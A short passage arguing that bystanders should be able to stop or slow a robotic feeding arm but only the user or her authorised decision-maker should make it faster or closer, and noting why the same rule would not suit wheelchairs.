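It also makes sense to let more people tighten a feeding arm's limits than loosen them. Anyone in the room should be able to stop the arm or make it gentler, but only the user, or someone with authority to decide for her, should be able to make it faster or bring it closer. That would protect the user from much of the pressure from hurried carers. The rule doesn't suit wheelchairs, because tighter limits reduce the driver's freedom, and a worried son could lower his mother's top speed to zero.
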